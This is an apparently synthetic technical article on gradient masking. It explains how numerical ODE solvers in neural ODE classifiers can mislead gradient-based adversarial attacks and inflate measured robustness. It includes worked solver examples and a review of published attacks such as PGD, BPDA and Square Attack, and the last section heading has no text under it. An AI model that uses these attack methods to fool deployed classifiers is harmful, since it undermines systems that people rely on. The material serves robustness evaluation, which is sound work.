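# Gradient masking from numerical solvers: when a solver's steps inflate measured robustness

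## What robust accuracy measures, and how gradients can mislead it

Gradient masking occurs when an attacker cannot use a neural network's gradients to find inputs that fool the network, even though such inputs exist. A gradient shows, for each number in the input, how much and in which direction the network's error changes when that number changes slightly. Most robustness tests follow the gradient towards larger error, so a network with misleading gradients can score well on them while remaining as easy to fool as before.

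Numerical solvers are one possible cause of gradient masking. A solver approximates the solution of an equation in steps, and some networks run one each time they classify an input. When such a network scores well on a robustness test, the solver may have made it harder to fool, or may only have made the gradient the test uses unreliable.

### Adversarial inputs and robust accuracy

Take a classifier that gives an image x one score per class and decides for the class with the highest score. An adversarial input is an altered image x′ that lies close to x and gets a wrong decision. With g for the scores and y for the correct class:

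‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and argmaxₖ gₖ(x′) ≠ y

The perturbation limit is written ε. Many image studies measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε at once. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is often 0.3.

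*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such small changes can do so much damage because they add up. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The change in output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε. At ε = 0.25, the method made a simple one-layer classifier misclassify 99.9% of the MNIST test digits.

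Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack has altered each of them within the limit. Inputs that it gets wrong from the start count as wrong, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Ideally the attack would try the worst input in the allowed set. No one can check them all, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separate what one wants to know from what one can measure. For an attack a that turns x into a(x):

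true adversarial risk = average over test inputs of [ largest loss at any x′ within ε of x ]

measured adversarial risk = average over test inputs of [ loss at a(x) ]

The loss grows as the classifier does worse. Since a(x) is only one of the candidates over which the maximum is taken, the measured risk can never exceed the true risk. Ordinary test error has no such bias. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true value. Finding an adversarial input proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but one may still exist when the search fails.

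Measured robust accuracy can be far higher than true robust accuracy. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues reduced that to 0% with their attack. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, showed no comparable drop from its 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof. For one MNIST model trained for provable robustness, verification guaranteed 93.32%, and the combined attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) left 93.96%. The true value therefore lies between these two figures, and few models have bounds this close together.

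### What gradient-based attacks need

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as linear around x, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ denotes the network's weights, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the input. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, computed at a single point. A tiny gradient does not weaken the attack as long as its signs are right. But if a component is exactly zero, the corresponding pixel doesn't move, and if the sign is wrong, the pixel moves the full ε in the wrong direction.

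Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller length α. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reads:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the result back within the perturbation limit whenever a step exceeds it. PGD needs gradient signs that are usable at every point along its path and remain valid over a distance of about α. When it has them, it is hard to beat with gradients alone. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. This conjecture assumes that the gradients are those of the network's actual loss.

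The loss function can spoil the gradient by itself. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. As p approaches 1, every term of the gradient shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores (its logits) by a large constant pushes p towards 1 without changing any decision. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in this state. Its ordinary accuracy was 81.30%, and a PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Their full set of attacks left 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which also leaves the decisions unchanged, was enough to restore much of PGD's strength.

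Gradient masking can arise without anyone intending it. Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced large logits through its training procedure. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank these logits, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and made the network predict a class of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting datasets, and traces them to the numerical instability of floating-point arithmetic.

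### Other attacks, and why evaluators combine them

The CW loss, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), replaces cross-entropy with the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and it does not flatten out merely because the network is confident. Extreme rescaling of the logits could still disturb it.

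SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient from outputs alone. It draws a random direction v in which each entry is +1 or −1, compares the loss at x + δv and x − δv for a small fixed δ, and averages the resulting slopes over many draws. Uesato and colleagues turned this old optimisation method into an attack for cases where the analytic gradient is missing or useless.

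Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate a gradient. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square patch, up to the perturbation limit, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The patches shrink as the search continues. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that attacks which estimate slopes from small differences, such as SPSA, can also suffer from gradient masking. If the loss is flat across the whole distance δ, the estimated gradient is zero, just like the true gradient.

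A transfer attack makes adversarial inputs on one model and tries them on another, the target. It does not use the target's gradients, but its success depends on how similar the two models are, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust.

AutoAttack, the set that Croce and Hein put together, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as fooled if any one of them succeeds:

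- PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size that the algorithm reduces when progress stalls
- the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision
- Square Attack

On 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The individual attacks sometimes failed badly. For one CIFAR-10 model, PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD on the rescaling-invariant loss reduced it to 0.00%. For another model, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its ordinary level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack can also overestimate robustness. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy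 at 53.10%, compared with 44.04% for the four attacks together. A model may therefore withstand a gradient-free attack only because that attack searches less effectively.

### Where the term comes from

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; conference version 2017). They used it for defences that build a model without useful gradients, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a neural network. They objected that these defences hide the model's sensitive directions without removing them. An attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, craft adversarial examples against the substitute, and use them on the target.

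In their MNIST experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained one network on FGSM inputs with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM on the network's own gradients succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while inputs made on the substitute succeeded on 38.54%, even though the direct attacker knows more. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against very small changes had masked the gradient, while training against larger ones had made the network more robust.

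Later authors widened the term "gradient masking". *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies it to any gradient that is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer intended this, and lists numerical difficulties among its examples.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the name "obfuscated gradients" to masking that follows from the way a defence is built, as opposed to masking that a network picks up in training. They distinguish three types:

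- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains an operation without a derivative or introduces numerical instability.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence feeds its output back in as input many times over, which amounts to an extremely deep network.

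A numerical solver could plausibly produce the first type through instability and the last through sheer repetition.

Athalye and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) against shattered gradients. The attacker runs the network unchanged to get its output, but computes the gradient with a similar, differentiable function in place of the part that shatters it. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps. To handle randomness, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which means following the average of the gradient over many random draws. When a loop makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes change variables so that the calculation no longer includes the loop.

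They tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model before classification, had claimed a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Its designers had dismissed an attack through the whole pipeline, citing vanishing gradients and the computation required. That attack, carried out with BPDA, reduced accuracy to 9%.

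Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, had reached 80% robust accuracy with adversarial training, but fell to 30%. This is lower than adversarial training achieves alone, apparently because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on the effect, and its robust accuracy remained at 47%. The count covers one conference in 2018, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is today.

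### Networks that run a solver

A residual network is a network in which each layer adds a correction to a running state h:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, θₜ)

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, start from the observation that this has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. With more layers and ever smaller steps, the sequence of corrections becomes, in the limit, a continuous motion:

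dh(t)/dt = f(h(t), t, θ)

This kind of network layer is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The input sets the starting state h(0), a learned function f gives the state's rate of change at each moment, and the output is the state h(T) at a fixed end time T. On MNIST, such a network had an error rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many parameters.

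The limit gives a way to construct neural ODEs, but it does not show that every deep residual network is close to one. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the distance between the two, and the bound shrinks to zero with depth only if the layers change smoothly from one to the next.

The equation generally has no closed-form solution, so a solver has to approximate one. A fixed-step solver divides the time from 0 to T into the same steps for every input. With Euler's method and N steps, it updates h to h + (T/N) · f(h, t, θ) N times, which is in effect a residual network with N layers. An adaptive solver chooses its step lengths for each input to keep its estimated error within a tolerance. *Opening the Blackbox* (2021) notes that the depth of the computation then depends on the input. Two nearly identical images may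 therefore go through different numbers of steps.

Chen and colleagues state that changing the solver's tolerance changes how the network behaves, and suggest that one could train at high accuracy and switch to a lower accuracy in use. The solver and its settings are therefore part of the model. The deployed function is the map from input to output that the model computes, including every solver step. It differs from the ideal equation, which the solver only approximates. To cause a wrong decision, an attacker has to fool the deployed function.

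A solver's output can be far from the exact solution of its equation. For example, the exact solution of dh/dt = −3h from time 0 to time 1 multiplies the starting value by e⁻³, about 0.05. A single Euler step computes h − 3h, which multiplies the starting value by −2. A deployed layer that uses this step is about 40 times as sensitive to its input as the exact solution, and it responds in the opposite direction. This is a real change in the model, and it hurts robustness. With another equation or step length, the change could improve robustness.

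Suppose the attacker differentiates the ideal equation, as the adjoint method approximately does, instead of the Euler step. This gives a gradient of +0.05, but the deployed function's gradient is −2. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so both push the input the wrong way. Measured robust accuracy may rise even though the layer has become easier to disturb.

A solver can change the deployed function, which may raise or lower true robust accuracy. It can also change only the gradient that the attacker receives, which leaves true robust accuracy unchanged but makes the measured figure too high. Both effects can occur in the same network. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes this mixed case for defences in general, where accuracy is high against attacks that use the network's gradients but only fair against attacks that do not, which suggests some real gain in robustness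 and some hidden weakness.

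## How a solver's steps can give an attack the wrong gradient

A solver can mislead a gradient-based attack in four ways. The output can jump between two nearby inputs when the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. The adjoint method can return the gradient of the ideal equation when the attacker needs the gradient of the deployed function. An adaptive solver's step lengths depend on the input, and software can handle this dependence badly. The gradient can also shrink over a long integration until the computer rounds it to zero. A fixed-step solver prevents the jumps and the step-length problem, but its gradients can still be those of the wrong function or shrink to zero.

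### How an adaptive solver sets its step length

An adaptive solver starts from the layer's current state y₀ and computes two estimates, y₁ and ŷ₁, of the state after a step of length h, using methods of different order. A method of order q has a single-step error that shrinks in proportion to h^(q+1) as h gets smaller. The gap between the two estimates therefore roughly measures the error in the less accurate one. Dopri5, a common choice for neural ODEs, computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate from six evaluations of f.

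The solver compares this gap with the error it is set to accept. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, give the rule for a state with n components:

err = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ ((y₁ᵢ − ŷ₁ᵢ) / scᵢ)² ), where scᵢ = atol + rtol · max(|y₀ᵢ|, |y₁ᵢ|)

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step and moves on. Otherwise it rejects the step, goes back to y₀ and tries a shorter one. In both cases it sets the next length to

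h_new = h · s · (1/err)^(1/(q+1))

where q is the lower of the two orders. The exponent follows from the scaling of the error. For Dopri5, q is 4, so halving the step divides the error by 2⁵ = 32, and an err of 32 calls for half the length. The safety factor s, often 0.8 or 0.9, makes another rejection less likely. Solvers also limit how far h can change at once, by default to between a fifth and ten times its old value in the code that Huang and colleagues describe. Some take earlier errors into account too, according to Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, a review of methods for differentiating solvers.

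The tolerance applies to the estimated error of each step, so the error in the final output can be larger or smaller than the tolerance. Because err depends on the state, the steps change as an attack alters the input. Huang and colleagues recorded the steps that Dopri5 took during a PGD attack on a neural ODE. At a tolerance of 0.1, it took two steps, and the point between them moved from 0.262 after one attack iteration to 0.244 after 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, it took three steps at first and four after 1,000 iterations.

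### Jumps in the output

As long as a small change to the input leaves the sequence of accepted and rejected steps the same, the deployed function is a fixed chain of operations and varies as smoothly as f and the step-size rule allow. The chain changes at an input where err is exactly 1 for some step. On one side of that input, the solver accepts the step. On the other, it rejects it and covers the same interval in shorter steps. The two calculations generally give different results, so the output jumps. The gradient on each side is correct for that side but contains no information about the jump.

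A layer whose state is a single number can show the effect. Suppose the state follows dy/dt = −1.5y, the input x is the state at time 0, and the output is the state at time 1. The exact output is e^(−1.5) · x, or about 0.223x. One Euler step gives x − 1.5x = −0.5x. Two Euler steps of half the size each multiply the state by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which gives 0.0625x.

The solver in this example estimates its error by comparing Euler's method with Heun's, a second-order method that averages the slopes at the start and end of the step. On this equation the two results differ by 1.125h²|y|. With an absolute tolerance of 1.125 and no relative tolerance, a full step has err = |x|, so the solver accepts it when x is at most 1. After an accepted step, the solver continues from the Euler result. After a rejection, it halves the step, which is simpler than using the formula above. For x slightly above 1,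 both half-steps pass the test.

| Input x | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | −0.350 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −0.450 |
| 1.00 | 1 | −0.500 |
| 1.05 | 2 | +0.066 |
| 1.10 | 2 | +0.069 |

Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the attacker starts from x = 0.9 with a perturbation limit of 0.2. The output is −0.45, and the attacker has to raise it above zero. The gradient is −0.5, which is correct, so the attack lowers x until it reaches 0.7. The output there is −0.35, and the class has not changed. But x = 1.05 is also within the limit and flips the class. A grid search with a spacing of 0.05 finds it.

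In this example, the exact solution has a positive output for every positive x, so no input between 0.7 and 1.1 would flip its class. The solver created the weakness, and its jump also kept the gradient from revealing it.

Random starting points help here. A uniform draw from the allowed range has a 25% chance of landing above 1, so the chance that ten draws all miss is about 6%. But an image has thousands of pixel values, and the region beyond a jump may fill a much smaller share of the allowed set.

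The jump at x = 1 is 0.5625, half the tolerance. It remains half the tolerance if the tolerance changes, because the solver first rejects the full step at x = atol/1.125, where the two results differ by 0.5625x. With a tolerance of 0.001125, the jump is about 0.0006. The solver rejects the half-steps at a larger input, where the jump is about 0.32 times the tolerance.

In a real network, the dynamics after the step can enlarge or shrink this difference. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, write the final error as the sum of the errors of all steps, each carried forward to the end time by the equation. A jump carries forward in the same way. It can change a decision only where two class scores already differ by less than the jump. Few inputs should meet this condition when the tolerance is tight and the dynamics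 do not amplify small differences much. A loose tolerance makes such inputs more common. Many jumps that are too small to change the class can still mislead an attack, because the slope between jumps may be opposite to the overall trend.

The output does not always jump when the number of steps changes. Many solvers, including the one in Driscoll and Braun's *Adaptive Runge–Kutta*, shorten the last step so that it ends exactly at the end time. An extra last step can then appear with almost zero length, so the output stays continuous and only its slope changes. The fourth step in Huang and colleagues' recording was probably such a step, since it ran only from 0.981 to 1.

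A more accurate derivative still gives no information about the function on the other side of a jump. *GradRepair-ODE* (Bi and Chia, 2026) describes a method with a similar limit, which checks gradients during training. On six synthetic systems, the method could correct misleading gradients by solving some of the equations more strictly. But for a system with a built-in discontinuity, it rejected the update because no recomputed gradient passed its test.

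### The adjoint method and the ideal equation

Direct back-propagation applies the chain rule to the operations that the solver carried out. Sapienza and colleagues call such methods "discretize-then-differentiate" and point out that the methods give the exact derivative of the numerical approximation, which need not be close to the derivative of the exact solution. This can be a drawback for a scientist studying the equation, but an attacker needs the derivative of the numerical approximation.

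The cost is memory, since back-propagation needs the states from every step. Chen and colleagues trained their neural ODEs with the adjoint method to avoid this. To derive it, let a(t) be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the state at time t, written as a row vector. Over a short time δ, the state moves from y(t) to approximately y(t) + δ · f(y(t), t). By the chain rule,

a(t) ≈ a(t + δ) · (I + δ · ∂f/∂y)

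where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting a(t + δ) from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero gives the adjoint equation:

da/dt = −a · ∂f/∂y

The loss gives a(T) at the end time T. Solving the equation backwards from T to 0 gives a(0), the gradient with respect to the layer's input. The derivation does not use the forward solver's steps.

For dy/dt = −1.5y, the adjoint equation is da/dt = 1.5a. Solving it backwards over a time of 1 multiplies a by 0.223, which is the slope of the exact solution with respect to the input x. If the forward solver always takes one full Euler step, the output is −0.5x, without jumps. With the class boundary at −0.4, the input x = 0.9 gives an output of −0.45, which the attacker has to raise above −0.4.

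- With the ideal equation's gradient, +0.223, the attack raises x to 1.1. The output falls to −0.55 and the attack fails.
- With the deployed function's gradient, −0.5, the attack lowers x to 0.7. The output rises to −0.35 and the class flips.

Only the measurement differs between the two cases. The example requires the attacker to solve the adjoint equation accurately. If the attacker also used a single Euler step, the result would be −0.5, which is correct. Greater accuracy makes the attack worse here because it brings the gradient closer to that of an equation the network does not follow.

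This agreement between the two Euler calculations depends on f being linear. Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019), in *ANODE*, work out the general case for one forward step of length 1 from y₀ to y₁:

correct gradient: ∂L/∂y₁ · (I + ∂f/∂y at y₀)

adjoint gradient from one Euler step: ∂L/∂y₁ · (I + ∂f/∂y at y₁)

The adjoint calculation starts from the end of the layer, so it uses the slope of f at the output instead of the input. If f is instead −1.5 · max(0, y), which is flat for negative states, one step from 0.9 still leads to −0.45, and the correct slope is still −0.5. But f has slope zero at −0.45, so the adjoint calculation gives +1. An attacker who uses it will again push x the wrong way, even though both solvers took the same single step.

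The two gradients get closer as the solver's steps get smaller. Sapienza and colleagues report that for Runge–Kutta methods, the family that includes Euler's method and RK4, the gradients converge at the same rate as the forward solution. This holds if none of the method's weights is zero and the forward and backward solves use the same coefficients.

#### Errors from running the equation backwards

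Solving the adjoint equation requires ∂f/∂y along the whole path, so it requires the states y(t). To save memory, Chen and colleagues' version discards these states and recovers them by solving the original equation backwards from y(T). The recovered path can differ from the one the network took.

In the example, one forward Euler step takes 0.9 to −0.45. Solving the equation exactly backward from there multiplies −0.45 by e^1.5, or about 4.48, and gives −2.02 instead of 0.9. The backward solution has no numerical error, but it starts from a point that the exact forward solution from 0.9 would not have reached. This does no harm when f is linear, because its slope is the same everywhere. When f is nonlinear, the adjoint method would evaluate the slopes at the wrong states.

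Zhuang and colleagues analysed the error in the recovered starting state for small constant steps. To leading order, each step contributes a forward error and a backward error, which have the same sign and add up when the method's order is odd. With an even-order method, they could cancel only if the layer left its input unchanged, meaning it had learned nothing. *MALI* (2021), which proposes a reversible solver, also attributes inaccurate gradients to this mismatch between the forward and backward paths.

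The problem is much worse with contracting dynamics, where the forward equation pulls nearby states together, because the backward equation then pushes them apart and magnifies every rounding error. For dy/dt = −100y over a time of 1, errors grow by a factor of e^100, about 3 × 10⁴³. Gholami and colleagues calculated that solving forward and then back to within 1% of the starting state takes about 200,000 steps. With a coefficient of −10,000 instead of −100, double-precision arithmetic cannot recover the starting state at all.

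Some of Gholami and colleagues' examples are closer to neural networks. For dy/dt = max(0, Wy), where W is a random matrix like those used to initialise weights, reversing the equation to single-precision accuracy took 10,000 steps with only 100 state components. Rescaling W to a moderate size made the reversal feasible. They also passed an MNIST image through a block with one random convolution and ran the block backwards. The recovered image looked nothing like the original, and an adaptive solver did not fix this.

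These errors affected training. On CIFAR-10, Gholami and colleagues found that networks trained with Chen and colleagues' method were less accurate than those trained with exact gradients, and that training diverged in the first epoch with an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver. Zhuang and colleagues halved the image classification error rate by storing the forward path.

Neither group attacked its networks. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input, but the adjoint method computes both from the same a(t) and recovered states. Errors that disrupt training could therefore also disrupt an attack. They might not, because an attack that uses only the gradient's signs can often succeed even when a fair number of them are wrong.

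Storing states removes the reconstruction error. Sapienza and colleagues rate the stability of the adjoint method as poor when it solves the state backwards and as good when it interpolates between stored states. But interpolation still only approximates the gradient of the ideal equation, so an attack on a coarse solver can still move in the wrong direction. Gholami and colleagues store only the input of each block, rerun the block's forward steps when needed, and back-propagate through them. This gives the gradient of the deployed function up to rounding.

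Such gradients no longer require excessive memory or time. *A Memory-Efficient Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Framework Based on High-Level Adjoint Differentiation* (2022) also differentiates the solver's steps, and reports training image classifiers up to twice as fast as the original neural ODE method. An evaluator who can use exact back-propagation has little reason to attack through the adjoint method. If only the adjoint method is available, its errors should be small when the forward and backward solves both use tight tolerances, f is smooth and the dynamics do not contract strongly.

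### Differentiating the step-size rule

Back-propagation through an adaptive solver raises a further question, because each step length hₖ depends on the input. Between jumps, the full derivative of the output has two parts:

d(output)/dx = ∂(output)/∂x with the steps held fixed + Σₖ ∂(output)/∂hₖ · dhₖ/dx

Some software computes both parts, while other software treats the step lengths as constants and computes only the first. Freezing the steps is an old remedy in numerical analysis, which Hans Georg Bock called internal numerical differentiation. The solver chooses its steps as usual, and is then differentiated as if those steps had been fixed in advance.

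The deployed function includes the step-size rule, so freezing the steps can give an attacker the wrong gradient. Take dy/dt = −1.5y again with the tolerance of 1.125, but let the solver use the real formula for the next step, with a safety factor of 0.8. Euler's method has order 1, so the exponent is 1/2. For x somewhat above 1, the solver rejects the full step, takes a step of h = 0.8/√x, and covers the remaining time in one more. The output is

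x · (1 − 1.5h) · (1 − 1.5(1 − h))

At x = 1.2, h is about 0.73 and the output is −0.068. The slope is −0.057 if h is held fixed. But a larger x also shortens the first step, which adds 0.378 and makes the full slope +0.32. If the sign of the output determines the class and x can change by at most 0.3, an attack that uses the gradient with h fixed lowers x to 0.9, where the output is −0.45. An attack that uses the full gradient raises x to 1.5, where the output is +0.015 and the class flips.

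This example depends on an extremely loose tolerance. When the solver is accurate, any reasonable set of steps gives nearly the same output. The second part is then usually small, so freezing the steps does little to weaken the attack.

Including the second part can also cause trouble of its own. When no limit on the step change applies, the formula for the next step gives

dh_new/dx = −(h_new/(q+1)) · (d err/dx)/err + (h_new/h) · dh/dx

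If err is close to zero, the first term can become very large. The second term passes on the sensitivity of the previous step length, so the effects can accumulate. As Zhuang and colleagues describe it, direct back-propagation also runs through every rejected attempt. If the solver averages m attempts per step, the chain of operations is about m times as deep. They warn that gradients may vanish or explode along this chain, as in any very deep network without shortcut connections.

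ACA (adaptive checkpoint adjoint) stores the accepted states and steps, treats the accepted step lengths as constants, and leaves the step-size search out of the gradient calculation. The paper that introduced ACA compared it with full back-propagation and the adjoint method on dy/dt = ky with the loss y(T)², using Dopri5 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. ACA had the smallest gradient error. That error was measured against the gradient of the exact solution, whereas an attacker needs the gradient of the deployed function. The two should be close at such a tight tolerance, so the result supports treating step lengths as constants when the solver is accurate, but it provides little evidence about solvers with loose tolerances.

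A gradient can be wrong even when the solver's tolerance is tight. Sapienza and colleagues show this with two coupled equations whose solution stays constant at 1 when a parameter a equals 1. They differentiated the sum of the solution's values with respect to a, at a tolerance of 10⁻¹². Automatic differentiation through the adaptive solver gave 6278 instead of the correct 212.7. Because the solution is constant, the estimated error is zero and the solver keeps lengthening its steps, which become far too long to track the changing derivative.

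The large value would probably mislead an attacker even if it were the program's exact slope at that point. With a slightly different a, the solution varies, so err is no longer zero and the solver takes shorter steps. The attacker can therefore learn little from the slope at a = 1 about the effect of changing a by a useful amount. Sapienza and colleagues fixed the problem by including the derivative's error in err. They also give an example in Diffrax, a solver library for JAX, where the derivative does not converge to the correct value as the tolerance goes to zero.

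Libraries treat the step-size rule differently. torchdyn, a neural ODE library for PyTorch, turns off gradient tracking in the function that adapts the step. According to the documentation of lyapax, a JAX package that measures how fast nearby solutions separate, Diffrax's step-size controller also blocks the gradient. For torchdiffeq, the PyTorch library that grew out of Chen and colleagues' work, an evaluator should check the code of the version in use. If two libraries differ on this point, attacks on the same network at the same tolerance can use different gradients.

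### Gradients that shrink to zero

Even exact back-propagation can produce a useless gradient when the equation contracts for a long time. In Zhuang and colleagues' test problem, the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting state y₀ is 2y₀ · e^(2kT). When k is negative, this gradient shrinks exponentially as the end time T increases. Athalye and colleagues described similar vanishing gradients in defences that repeat an operation many times.

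A small gradient is not a sign of masking by itself. If the dynamics shrink every difference between inputs, the network really does respond less to small changes. A tiny gradient masks something only if another class lies within the perturbation limit. An equation with two resting points shows how this can happen:

dy/dt = y − y³

Positive states move towards 1 and negative states towards −1. If the sign of the output decides the class, the boundary is at zero. An input of x = 0.1 is easy to attack, since x = −0.01 is only 0.11 away and ends up in the other class. For large T, the slope of the exact solution is about e^(−2T)/x³ for positive x, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 0.1 and T = 10.

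At T = 10 the sign is still correct, so FGSM would move x in the right direction and flip the class with a limit of 0.11. At T = 60 the slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁵⁰, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in single precision, the usual format for neural networks (about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵). The gradient therefore rounds to zero, and FGSM doesn't move x. Double precision can represent the slope, so repeating the attack in double precision would restore the correct sign.

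Gradient-free attacks can fail earlier. At T = 20, the outputs for x = 0.09 and x = 0.11 both round to 1 in single precision, so SPSA with a small δ estimates a slope of zero. Accurate back-propagation still gives a slope of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the correct sign. A search that tries larger changes would find the other class without any gradient. A similar difficulty can affect networks that iterate toward a fixed point and stop after a limited number of iterations, although stopping early also changes the function the network computes.

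Many neural ODEs run only from time 0 to time 1, so a gradient has to contract very fast to round to zero. Even at Gholami and colleagues' rate of −100, it shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which single precision can just represent. Rounding to zero is therefore unlikely in a short integration with moderate contraction, unless the loss function also shrinks the gradient. When it does happen, a tighter tolerance does not help, because the exact solution has the same tiny slope.

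## Early claims that neural ODEs resist attacks, and solver tolerance as a defence

In 2019 and 2020, three groups reported that neural ODEs were harder to fool than ordinary image classifiers. One group used a fixed-step solver, which limits how much the solver can mask gradients. The other two used Dopri5, an adaptive-step solver, and one of these groups then proposed changing the solver's tolerance as a defence.

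### Neural ODEs compared with convolutional networks

*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared pairs of networks with the same first layers and final classifier. Between these, one network had a neural ODE and the other had ordinary convolutional layers with a skip connection. The two had nearly the same number of weights, about 140,000 each for MNIST.

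They solved the equation from time 0 to time 1 in ten Euler steps and trained by differentiating through these steps. They probably attacked with the same gradients, in which case FGSM and PGD followed the gradient of the deployed function. Fixed steps also rule out jumps and errors from adapting the step size.

The table gives their PGD results for networks trained on clean images and noisy copies. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and TisODE is a modified neural ODE described below. The percentages cover only images the network classified correctly before the attack, so they are somewhat higher than robust accuracy as defined earlier.

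| Data | Limit ε | Convolutional network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 32.4% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3/255 | 28.6% | 29.8% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The neural ODE had a large advantage over the convolutional network on MNIST and SVHN, but on the ImageNet images its lead was about as large as the variation between training runs.

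Some of the neural ODE's advantage may come from repeated computation, since it applies its middle layers ten times and the convolutional network applies them once. In the main MNIST experiment, which used clean training images, the neural ODE scored 42.1% against FGSM at ε = 0.3 and the convolutional network scored 24.0%. In an appendix, also with clean training images, Yan and colleagues gave both networks 20 evaluations. They halved the neural ODE's Euler step and built the other network from 20 chained residual blocks with shared weights. The neural ODE then scored 53.4% and the residual network 49.7%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to under 4.

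Tests with random noise give some evidence of robustness that does not depend on gradients. Under strong Gaussian noise on MNIST, the neural ODE trained on clean images kept 73.2% accuracy and the convolutional network 56.4%. The neural ODE was therefore probably less sensitive to small changes in general, but accuracy under random noise is weak evidence about the worst change an attacker could find. Yan and colleagues ran no gradient-free attack and did not report how many steps PGD took. Huang and colleagues describe their result as much weaker than what adversarial training achieved at the time.

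### Why non-crossing curves do not guarantee robustness

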